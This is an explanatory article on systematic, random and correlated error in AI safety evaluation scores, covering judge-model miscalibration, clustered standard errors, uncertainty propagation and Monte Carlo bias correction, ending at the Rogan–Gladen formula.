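# Systematic and random error in AI safety evaluations, and how to carry both into the reported metric

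## Random, systematic and correlated error in a safety score

A safety evaluation of a language model is a measurement. Evaluators send the model a set of test prompts, have people or another model label each response safe or unsafe, and publish a number. That number is often the share of responses labelled unsafe, called the attack success rate when the prompts are attacks (attempts to talk the model into something it should refuse). It serves as an estimate of the unsafe rate, the share of responses that are truly unsafe. The published figure always differs somewhat from the quantity it estimates, because it depends on which prompts the evaluators picked, how they phrased them, and who or what labelled the responses. Some of the resulting errors vary independently from one prompt to the next and shrink as the evaluators add prompts. Others affect every response in the same direction, and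 adding more prompts of the same kind does not reduce them.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for these errors, but AI researchers have only recently started using them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally short on standardisation, repeatability and precision.

### From the prompts to the percentage

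In an invented example, a company wants to know how often its chat model gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Evaluators collect 1,000 such requests, put each into the same template, and send each to the model once. Each prompt and its response together form one item. A second language model, the judge, labels the responses and marks 125 of them unsafe. The company publishes 12.5% as its estimate of the unsafe rate.

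The error in the 12.5% score depends on what the score is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand and metrologists call the measurand. Here it might be the share of responses that trained annotators would label unsafe, over all harmful requests that users send in English, in any ordinary phrasing, at the product's default settings. Evaluators must define this quantity more fully when they want a more precise result. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international guide on measurement uncertainty, gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The temperature and pressure must be stated if the bar's length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. Similarly, an evaluator can probably leave the phrasing of requests unspecified if the score only needs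 to distinguish 10% from 40%, but must specify it to rank a model at 12.5% below a model at 11.5%.

Error can enter at the first step, the choice of prompts. The 1,000 requests are one sample from a much larger set, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. If the evaluators drew the requests independently, this variation is random error, which is independent across items or repeated runs, so averaging reduces it. If all the requests came from one public collection that is skewed towards, say, questions about drugs, another thousand from that collection would have the same skew. This is systematic error, which all or many items share.

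Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists prompt format among the four main causes of unstable scores, along with random sampling of outputs, disagreement among annotators or judges, and the choice of benchmark items. A prompt template that happens to make the model more cautious does so on all 1,000 requests.

The model then writes its responses, choosing its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model may refuse a request once and answer it fully the next time, and this variation averages out over items. The temperature setting is the same for the whole run, so its effect does not average out. Setting it to zero mostly hides the variation, because the model then picks the most likely word fragment at every step, even if another was almost as likely.

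Labelling adds both random and systematic error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces random labelling error to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgement and chance in the model's output. Its examples of systematic error are a model that scores consistently higher than human annotators and one that consistently misclassifies certain topics. The second kind of error affects only some items. For example, a judge that mistakes fiction for instructions will err on most role-play requests and do well on other items. Errors that tend to occur together like this are correlated, and the extreme case is an error that every item shares in full.

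Even the final division can introduce error. The percentage can change if the evaluators drop responses their software failed to parse and those are mostly the long, detailed ones.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Suppose that trained annotators now label the same 1,000 responses, and take their labels as the truth for the moment.

| | Judge labels unsafe | Judge labels safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
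| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels correctly, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels correctly, 855 out of 900, or 95%. Youden's J is their sum minus one, or 0.75. If J were zero, the judge would flag safe and unsafe responses at the same rate, and its labels would carry no information about safety.

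Precision is the share of the judge's "unsafe" labels that are right: 80 out of 125, or 64%. Unlike the other figures it depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are. Give the same judge a safer model, with only 10 unsafe responses in 1,000, and it will catch about 8 of them while raising about 50 false alarms, so its precision falls to roughly 14%. (Metrologists use the word differently. For them precision is the closeness of agreement between independent results, as NIST's *Terminology* (1994), from the US standards institute, explains.)

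The true rate in the table is 10%, and the company published 12.5%. Even if the judge's mistakes were independent of one another, they would not cancel, because false alarms have 900 chances to occur and misses have only 100. Doubling the number of items would also double the expected surplus of false alarms over misses, so the published rate would stay 2.5 points too high. The scatter in the judge's mistakes is random error, while their average effect on the rate is systematic error.

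A judge can also be close to human ratings on average but unreliable on individual responses. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared ratings by language models with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. For safety and relevance, the models rated only about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than people did, but their consistency with the human ratings was poor, and the study concludes that correcting the average offset would not be enough. Poor consistency matters most to someone who relies on the rating of a single response. It matters less in an average over many responses, provided the errors are independent across responses.

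### Bias, variance and coverage

Suppose the estimand is exactly 10%. If the evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, with the same template and judge but 1,000 fresh requests each time, their results would scatter around 12.5%. The bias is the difference between that average and the estimand, 2.5 points. The variance is the mean squared distance of the results from their own average, and its square root is the standard error. For a proportion p from n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 1,000), or about 1.05 points.

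A 95% confidence interval usually runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, in this case from about 10.5% to 14.5%. It is a naive interval, because it treats item sampling as the only source of error. Coverage is how often intervals built in a given way contain the quantity they are meant to estimate, and a 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%. With a constant bias of 2.5 points, a normal approximation gives the following:

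| Items | Standard error | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 points | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.05 points | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.33 points | practically 0% |

When a confidence interval omits systematic error, more data narrows it around the wrong value. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in simulations where the omitted error came from the choice of prompt wording and judge.

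### When the same error is systematic and when it is random

The bias in this example depended on the decision to keep the template and the judge the same across the imagined repetitions. NIST's definitions, taken from the international vocabulary of metrology, also assume fixed conditions. Random error is the result minus the mean of infinitely many measurements under repeatability conditions, which include the same procedure, observer and instrument. Systematic error is that mean minus the value of the measurand. Any error caused by something the evaluators hold constant across repetitions is therefore systematic. NIST adds that people often extend the idea of random error to changed conditions, such as results from many different observers, and then an observer's personal bias becomes part of the random error.

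A judge is an observer in this sense. Suppose judge A is lenient and reports an unsafe-response rate 2 points too low. An evaluator who always uses A has a fixed bias of −2 points. Another evaluator picks a judge at random from a large pool whose biases average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. For this second evaluator, leniency is a variance component, the part of the score's variance that comes from one source. Averaging over four judges from the pool would cut its standard deviation from 2 points to 1, by the same square-root rule that applies to items. But if the second evaluator uses only one judge, the published score includes that judge's full bias, and adding prompts will not reduce it.

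Whether a source of error counts as random or fixed depends on the claim the evaluators want to make. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, since the target is a score over all the items and wordings that might have come up. He treats judge model and temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge on purpose, with no population of judges in mind, and he compares temperature to a dose. Averaging within one design shrinks only the random components. To shrink the fixed ones, evaluators have to average across designs, with several judges or several temperatures. If they don't, he recommends reporting how far the score moves from one choice to another. His own method does not fully separate the two kinds of error. His interval for an average over several judges includes variance for generalising to new judges, and he notes that this makes it too wide, with 99 to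 100% coverage, when the target is only the fixed panel.

Sampling more judges also does not remove an error they all share. If every judge in the pool is lenient, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data, the average score will be too lenient as well, and the judges' close agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates this with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Messing likewise restricts his framework to reliability and treats a judge's correctness as a separate question that requires outside ground truth.

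A random error in one measurement may also become a systematic error in another that uses the first result as an input (JCGM). Suppose the evaluators want to correct for false alarms. They take a calibration set of 100 responses that trusted annotators have labelled safe, and count how many the judge flags. At a specificity of 95% they should expect 5, but by chance they see 3. They conclude that the judge flags 3% of safe responses, so among 900 safe responses they subtract 27 false alarms when there were really 45. The result is 1.8 points higher than it would be with the right correction. They then apply the same 3% to nine other models, and each of those scores is too high by about as much. The error came from randomly drawing the 100 responses, but it is systematic across all the scores corrected with that 3%.

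How strongly the errors are correlated depends on the uncertainty in the rest of the procedure. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates several resistors against one standard resistor, whose own value is uncertain by one part in ten thousand. If each comparison is equally uncertain, the errors of any two resistors have a correlation of 0.5. If the comparisons have one-tenth of that uncertainty, the correlation rises to 0.99, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the standard. Results from large test sets that share one small calibration set have strongly correlated errors for the same reason. Most of the shared error cancels in the difference between two models, but all of it remains when one model is compared with a limit, such as a maximum unsafe rate of 10%. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that leaving out a source of uncertainty,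 or a dependence between sources, can lead to wrong decisions in such checks against a specification.

### Type A and Type B

The same component of uncertainty can be random in one calculation and systematic in the next, so metrologists classify uncertainties by how they are evaluated. A Type A evaluation uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation uses any other means. NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* lists scientific judgement based on earlier data, general knowledge of the instruments, manufacturers' specifications and calibration reports. Both types give a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation.

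It is tempting to read A as "random" and B as "systematic", and NIST states flatly that the letters have nothing to do with those terms. All four combinations occur in the unsafe rate:

| | Type A: from repeated observations | Type B: by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Random effect | Spread between items, from the 1,000 labels | Run-to-run variation, taken from the developer's report on an earlier version |
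| Systematic effect | False-alarm rate of the judge, from the calibration set | Effect of a template that nobody varied, from an expert's guess |

For the last cell, an expert thinks that the template could shift the rate by up to 3 points either way and has no reason to favour any value in that range. A uniform distribution from −3 to +3 has a standard deviation of 3/√3, about 1.7 points. The total includes both this and the 1.05 points from item sampling.

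One objection is that a fixed offset has no distribution, because it is the same in every repetition, and so should not be treated like noise. JCGM concedes that such an offset could not be included under a strict frequency reading of probability. It instead reads probability as a degree of belief, so that the distribution describes what the evaluators know about the offset. This loses some appearance of rigour, but Type A figures can be poor as well. A standard deviation estimated from ten normally distributed observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and one estimated from three, such as the spread across three judges, by 52%. Neither Type A nor Type B evaluation covers an effect nobody has thought of, which adds to the error but is missing from the stated uncertainty.

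*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that metrologists developed their concept of uncertainty for quantities, and that the core guides do not address classification models. This limits what safety evaluations can borrow from metrology. The concept applies to an unsafe rate, which is a quantity, but less easily to the single label "unsafe" on one response.

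### Two rulers and ten names

Andrey Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN who now studies the behaviour of AI models independently, argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that AI research papers often leave out the systematic half. Particle physicists commonly report a result with two separate uncertainties, one statistical and one systematic. Seryakov offers his post as an extension of Evan Miller's paper "Adding Error Bars to Evals", which covers the statistical one. (NIST would rather keep the adjectives for errors and not speak of "systematic uncertainty" at all, but physicists do.)

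His example is measuring a cube with a ruler. Measuring the same side several times shows the statistical uncertainty, but the ruler itself could also be wrong, which few people think to check. When he taught experimental physics, he bought two shop rulers whose centimetres had different lengths.

His experiment began as a test for sexism. He gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one fixed situation in two-player poker, with a queen and a four in hand, and asked it to fold, call or raise. The only information about the opponent was a name. He ran each name 400 times, and a baseline without a name 1,000 times. With one male and one female name, he found a significant difference and concluded that the model was sexist. He then widened the test to ten names, the five most popular for boys and the five most popular for girls in the United States in 2024. At temperature 0.7, the model played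 more aggressively against Charlotte and much less so against Emma, so the effect now seemed to depend on the particular name rather than on gender. At temperature 1, some names still changed the model's play, but they were different names, and in some cases the effect was reversed.

This is a small, informal study with one main model and one poker hand, and chance may account for part of the reshuffling. If the model raises about half the time, the difference between a name and the baseline has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Ten names at two temperatures make twenty comparisons, of which one should look significant at the 5% level by chance, and Seryakov describes no correction for that. All ten names at a given temperature also share one baseline, so chance error in the baseline shifts all ten differences in the same direction. The experiment still shows that a conclusion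 can depend on a choice that looked harmless, since the first conclusion rested on two names and running each name 400 times did not reveal the problem.

Seryakov recommends varying conditions that ought not to matter. If the result changes, researchers can add the change to the stated uncertainty or restrict the conclusion to the conditions they tested. Restricting the conclusion narrows the estimand, which is often the better choice for temperature, since a company that ships its model at 0.7 has little use for a score at 1. For adding to the uncertainty, he suggests taking the maximum and minimum over the variations, but he calls the evaluation of systematic effects an art with no mathematical foundation. JCGM agrees that the work cannot be purely mathematical, but it does provide the mathematics for combining the effects once someone has judged their size. It also warns against using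 the largest conceivable deviation in that calculation, because the total then has no clear meaning. The evaluator has to convert the range into a standard deviation first, as with the template above.

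## How shared errors add up in an average

Once evaluators have a standard deviation for a systematic effect, they can put it into the same formula as item-sampling error and calculate the number of items beyond which the systematic effect is larger.

### One error that every item shares

Suppose the evaluators pick one judge at random from a pool of plausible judges and use it for all n items. The label of item i, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, is then

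yᵢ = θ + B + eᵢ

Here θ is the true unsafe rate. B is the shared error, the amount by which this judge overstates or understates the rate, and it is the same for every item. eᵢ is whatever is particular to item i, such as an unusually easy request or a one-off slip by the judge. Over the whole pool, B has mean zero and standard deviation b. The eᵢ have mean zero and standard deviation s, and are independent of one another and of B.

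The mean label is θ + B + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. B survives in full, because adding n copies of it and dividing by n gives B again. The eᵢ partly cancel. Their sum has a variance of ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The variance of the score is therefore

Var(ȳ) = b² + s²/n

The two terms are equal when n = s²/b², the crossover size n*. Item sampling contributes more of the variance below n*, and the shared error contributes more above it.

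For an unsafe rate of 10%, a single label has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so s is about 0.3, or 30 percentage points. (The 0.09 already includes b², but the difference is negligible here.) If b is 3 points, about two-thirds of the judges in the pool would report between 7% and 13%. Then n* = 900/9 = 100 items, a small test set by current standards.

| Items | Error from item sampling | Total error | Naive 95% interval | Interval with both errors | Coverage of the naive interval |
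|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | ±5.9 | ±8.3 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 3.1 points | ±1.9 | ±6.2 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 3.0 points | ±0.6 | ±5.9 | 15% |

Total error falls slightly with more data, from 3.1 points at 1,000 items to 3.0 at 10,000. Coverage still gets worse, because the naive interval shrinks to a third of its width while the error stays almost the same. At 10,000 items, the interval contains the true rate only if the judge's own error is below about 0.6 points, which is true of only 15% of the judges in the pool. When n is far above n*, coverage is roughly 1.56 × √(n*/n), so using a hundred times as many items reduces coverage to a tenth.

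These percentages are averages over the pool. An evaluator who always uses the same judge has the constant bias of the earlier example, where coverage was practically zero at 10,000 items. If that judge happens to be almost exact, coverage is close to 95% instead, but the evaluator cannot determine from the 10,000 labels which case applies.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found the same decline in simulations where the shared error had a more complicated form. It generated 500 datasets per configuration and ranked models from the judges' comparisons. A standard ranking method that treats all judges as equally reliable produced intervals with too little coverage, and the shortfall grew with the amount of data. A method that also estimated each judge's reliability kept coverage close to 95%. Its intervals were also shorter,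 because it could give unreliable judges less weight. When the data contain some information about the judges, correct coverage does not always require wider intervals.

A judge's errors can also cancel out by chance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that labelled 60%, 70% or 80% of both safe and unsafe responses correctly. Intervals around the uncorrected rate contained the true rate far less often than they should, except when the true rate was 50%, where misses and false alarms are equally common and cancel. At a true rate of 10%, a judge with 80% accuracy would give a measured rate of 26%.

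### The same formula with a correlation

Statisticians often describe shared error by the correlation it produces between items. Two labels from the same judge both contain B, so their covariance is b². Each has a total variance of σ² = b² + s², and the correlation between them is ρ = b²/(b² + s²). In the example this is 9/909, or about 0.01. The variance of the mean becomes

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

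Even a correlation of 0.01 between labels can matter in a large sample, because there are far more pairs of items than items. The variance of a sum of 1,000 labels contains 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances, and at this correlation the covariances add up to about ten times as much as the variances.

Dividing n by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent labels that would estimate the rate equally well. In the example, the effective sample size is about 50 for 100 items, 92 for 1,000, and 100 for 10,000. As n grows, it approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 101 here. Labels from one judge in this pool on 10,000 items therefore estimate the true rate as precisely as labels on 100 items with a newly drawn judge for each.

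The crossover n* is sensitive to the size of the shared error b because it varies as 1/b². At a 10% unsafe rate, n* is 36 for b = 5 points, 900 for b = 1 point and 3,600 for b = 0.5 points. The crossover also depends on the unsafe rate. If b is always 30% of the true rate, it is 3 points at a rate of 10% and 0.3 points at a rate of 1%. n* then rises from 100 to 1,100 as the rate falls to 1%, since rare events need many more items before sampling error becomes small relative to the rate. Researchers usually measure b with experiments that vary the judge and the prompt wording.

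Evaluators can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed number of labels between judges and items. If one judge labels 1,000 items, the standard error is 3.1 points. Four judges from the pool could instead each label the same 250 items, which also takes 1,000 labels. If the judges' errors are independent, the variance is then 9/4 + 900/250 = 5.85, and the standard error is 2.4 points.

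Sampling several responses to each request can reduce only part of s²/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance between items into the variance of the items' own average scores, which exists because some requests are more likely than others to get an unsafe response, and the chance variation between responses to the same request. Taking K responses to each request divides the chance variation by K and leaves the rest unchanged. If the items' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response cuts the sampling variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. The same judge still scores every response, so b² stays in the total.

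### Items in related groups

Many errors fall between the two extremes, affecting several items but not all of them. Safety test sets often contain the same harmful request in several phrasings or languages. If the model answers a request in English, it will probably answer the French version too, so the second result adds less information than the result of a new request would.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, a technique from the social sciences. It starts with the naive variance and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group (or cluster):

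SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

The sum covers every pair of different items within a group, counting each pair in both orders. If two related items both score above the overall mean, or both below it, the product of their deviations is positive and increases the standard error. If items in a group are no more alike than items in different groups, the products roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the naive one. Suppose 1,000 items consist of 500 requests, each phrased in two ways, with an unsafe rate of 10%, and both phrasings always get the same label. The naive standard error is 0.95 points, while the clustered one is 1.34, the same as for 500 independent items.

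He applied the method to Anthropic models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths problem in ten languages. The last column below is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Items | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
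| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The inflation depends on the size of the groups and how alike their items are. For MGSM, where every group has ten items, a ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, so its inflation is small. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow. Ten phrasings of one harmful request form the same kind of group as ten translations of one maths problem, though none of the three benchmarks is a safety test.

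The formula assumes that the groups are independent, and an error that every item shares violates this. Putting all the items into one group does not help, because the sum then runs over all pairs, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. The shared error B is in both the label and the mean, so it cancels in each deviation yᵢ − ȳ, leaving eᵢ minus the average of the e's. So no calculation that uses only the spread of labels within one run can detect an error that is constant across the run. Evaluators have to change the judge, compare it with trusted labels, or supply b from expert judgement.

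Grouping becomes difficult when items share errors in more than one way. Suppose evaluators put 100 requests into each of ten templates, and one of the templates makes the model more cautious. Grouping the 1,000 items by request accounts for the similarity between versions of the same request, but it misses the effect of the template, which is present in all 100 groups. Grouping by template accounts for that effect but misses the similarity within requests. It also leaves only ten groups, which are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

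*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that computes confidence intervals by resampling whole groups. Resampling is an alternative to Miller's formula, and like the formula it cannot detect an error common to all groups. The paper attributes Miller's threefold inflation to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage.

### The general propagation law

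So far the score has been a plain average. Evaluators also subtract scores, weight them, correct them and combine them into indices. For any metric y that they calculate from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, JCGM (2008) gives a general law of propagation:

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of inputs i and j. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the partial derivative of y with respect to xᵢ, or how much the metric changes per unit change in that input. If a program computes the metric and there is no formula to differentiate, evaluators can rerun it with the input raised and then lowered by its standard uncertainty, and take half the difference between the two results as cᵢuᵢ. For a mean of n labels, every cᵢ is 1/n and every correlation is ρ, so the law reduces to the formula with (n − 1)ρ above.

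The covariance terms in the second sum can make up most of the total. In a variant of JCGM's resistor example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard and connects them in series. The standard has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, which carries over in full to each resistor. The correct uncertainty of the 10,000-ohm total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Without the covariance terms, the result would be 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 ohms.

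Evaluators can avoid estimating all these correlations by making the common cause a separate input, as JCGM recommends. The equation yᵢ = θ + B + eᵢ does this for the judge's shared error, B. The remaining errors are then independent, and the covariance terms disappear. The same approach works for an error that affects only part of the test set. Suppose a fifth of the items are role-play requests, and the judge's rate on these is uncertain by 10 points. The sensitivity coefficient is 0.2, so this error contributes 2 points to the uncertainty of the overall score.

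Several systematic effects combine in the same way. In the company's evaluation with 1,000 items, item sampling contributes 0.95 points, the choice of judge 3 points, and the use of a single template 1.7 points. If the three are independent, the total is √(0.9 + 9 + 3), or 3.6 points. The judge and template errors could be correlated if the evaluators estimated both from the same small set of human labels, because a mistake in those labels would distort both estimates. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the total to 4.3 points, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 2.8.

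The law of propagation of uncertainty is exact for sums, differences and averages. For other functions it is an approximation, because it replaces the function with a straight line through the estimate. This is good enough if the slope hardly changes over the plausible range of the inputs. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to 10% of requests, with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points. The probability of at least one unsafe response in ten independent attempts is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The slope at this point is 3.9, so the law gives an uncertainty of about 12 points and a 95% interval from 42% to 88%. Putting the ends of the original interval, 4.1% and 15.9%, directly into the function gives 34% to 82%. The straight-line interval is too high at both ends, and it is symmetric about 65% when it should extend further below than above.

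Curvature also shifts the estimate. To second order, for independent normal inputs, the expected value of the metric differs from f(x₁, x₂, …) by half the sum of each second derivative times the squared uncertainty of its input. In the example with ten attempts, this lowers the estimate from 65% to about 63%. Bich (2025) points out in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)* that the main text of the metrology guide corrected the uncertainty for curvature but never mentioned correcting the estimate, although some annexes did. The amendment that removes this inconsistency came out in July 2026 as part of ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026).

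The first-order law's straight-line approximation can fail completely where the slope is zero. Bich gives the example of measuring the height of a column of liquid with a scale that may lean slightly. The true height is the reading times the cosine of the angle. The cosine is flat at an angle of zero, so under the first-order law the lean contributes no uncertainty, even though any lean makes the reading too high. The approximation is also unreliable for ratios whose denominator could be close to zero, such as the percentage reduction in unsafe responses from a baseline that was already low. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't need a straight-line approximation, and Bich calls it the authoritative method when there is no prior knowledge about the measurand.

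### When the claim is a difference

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and a shared error may then largely cancel. Let the judge's errors on models A and B each have a standard deviation of b, with a correlation of r. The metric is A's score minus B's, so the sensitivity coefficients are +1 and −1, and the covariance term is negative. The judge's contribution to the variance of the difference is

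b² + b² − 2rb² = 2b²(1 − r)

If the judge error in each of two scores has a standard deviation of b = 3 points, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points when the correlation between the two errors is r = 0, 3 points at r = 0.5 and 1.3 points at r = 0.9. It vanishes only at r = 1. Below r = 0.5, the difference has a larger judge error than either score. This can easily happen if two companies each publish a rate from their own judge and a reader subtracts one from the other.

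To estimate the effect, evaluators can have several judges score both models. Suppose three judges report 8%, 10% and 13% for model A, and 5%, 8% and 10% for model B. Each model's rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but the differences are 3, 2 and 3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The implied r is 0.97. Three judges are too few for a reliable figure, but these results suggest that the difference varies much less between judges than the rates do.

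Using the same judge for both models removes only a constant offset from the difference between them. The judge from the first table, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, reports 12.5% for a model with a true rate of 10% and 20% for one with a true rate of 20%, so a true difference of 10 points becomes 7.5. Identical error rates on both models multiply the difference by Youden's J, here 0.75, which shrinks it without reversing it. Error rates that differ between the models can reverse it, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the key risk when evaluators calibrate a judge once and apply the result to every model.

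Item-sampling error also partly cancels when both models receive the same items, because some requests are hard for most models to refuse. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the two models' score differences on each item. In his example, the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He writes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but with the covariance he gives, 1/24, pairing cuts it by half, from 1/6 to 1/12. With this correction, his method needs about 727 items to detect a 3-point difference, rather than the 969 he estimated.

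If c is the correlation between the models' item-specific errors, the full variance of the difference is 2b²(1 − r) + 2s²(1 − c)/n, and the crossover moves to s²(1 − c)/(b²(1 − r)). For b = 3, s = 30, c = 0.5 and r = 0.9, it is 500 items instead of 100. Whether shared error dominates thus depends on the number of items, the size of the shared error, and whether the claim is about one model's rate or a difference between two. With the same b, s and c, the judge's share of the variance is:

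| Claim | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate of one model | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Difference between two models, r = 0.9 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Difference between two models, r = 0 | 67% | 95% | over 99% |

Chandrahas compared the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions, testing all 36 pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, the three smallest (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. His test covers only item sampling, and he notes that the source does not specify whether all nine scores came from the same evaluation setup. If each score came from a different setup with an independent shared error of 1 point, that error alone would give every difference a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The gaps of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 points would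 then also stop being significant, leaving only those of 5.7 and 6.2.

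## Monte Carlo propagation of input errors, step by step

To carry input uncertainty into a metric with the Monte Carlo method, evaluators draw a plausible value for every uncertain input, compute the metric from those values, and repeat this many thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty of the metric. The method does not require derivatives, so it works for any metric that a program can compute.

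Metrologists call this the propagation of distributions, and JCGM set it out in 2008 in Supplement 1 to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. Epidemiologists use a version called probabilistic bias analysis. A typical problem is a study that records some smokers as non-smokers, where recruiting more patients does not reduce the share misrecorded. Fox, MacLehose and Lash's textbook *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data* (2021) collects the methods. Their paper *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis* describes systematic error as ubiquitous in epidemiology but rarely quantified, and suggests that a lack of adaptable software may be part of the reason.

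Probabilistic bias analysis draws the error rates from distributions. Correcting a result once, with the best available error rates, is simpler, but Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* warns that this treats one set of rates as the right one and leads to overconfidence in the corrected figure.

Some AI papers use "Monte Carlo" in a narrower sense. *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wadi and Fredette, 2025) proposes sampling a model's answers many times, because a single answer per question ignores the randomness of the output. Repeated sampling measures the variation between runs, but not the errors from the judge, the template or the calibration set, which stay the same in every run. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), the statistician recommends rerunning machine-learning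 models from different starting points, but regards the result as only an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty.

In the propagation of distributions, the random numbers represent what the evaluators do not know about the inputs. JCGM points out that the problem is deterministic, because the chosen formula and input distributions determine the distribution of the metric. Random draws are only a convenient way to calculate it.

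### The algorithm

1. Write the metric as a function of its inputs. Give every shared error its own input, such as the judge's specificity or the effect of the template, even if the best estimate of that effect is zero.
2. Give each input a distribution that expresses what the evaluators know about it. If they know only two limits, JCGM assigns a uniform distribution. If they have a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, it assigns a normal one. For an error rate counted in a calibration set, a beta distribution is convenient, because it covers only values between 0 and 1.
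3. Draw the inputs for one simulated evaluation. Draw each shared input once and use that value for every item it affects. Draw independent errors separately for each item, or draw their combined effect on the average directly.
4. Keep known correlations. Inputs that depend on each other need a joint distribution. If one input affects several models, use the same drawn value for all of them.
5. Compute the metric from the drawn values and store the result.
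6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for example 100,000 times, and sort the results. Their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty of the metric, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.
7. Freeze one input at its best estimate, rerun the simulation, and note how far the standard deviation falls. Do this for each input in turn.

For the last step, JCGM instead holds every input but one fixed and takes the remaining standard deviation as that input's contribution. If the metric is not a simple sum, these contributions need not add up to the total, and JCGM then regards a table of them as a qualitative tool.

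The interval in step 6 leaves out 2.5% of the results at each end. When the results are skewed, a shorter interval can also contain 95% of them. In JCGM's illustration, the step 6 interval is 1.76 units long and the shorter one is 1.69. The difference is small, but JCGM asks laboratories to report which interval they used.

### Correcting an unsafe rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. On a separate calibration set, the judge correctly labelled 45 of 50 unsafe responses and 190 of 200 safe ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 95%.

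The judge flags truly unsafe responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and safe ones at a rate of one minus its specificity. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the share of flagged responses is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

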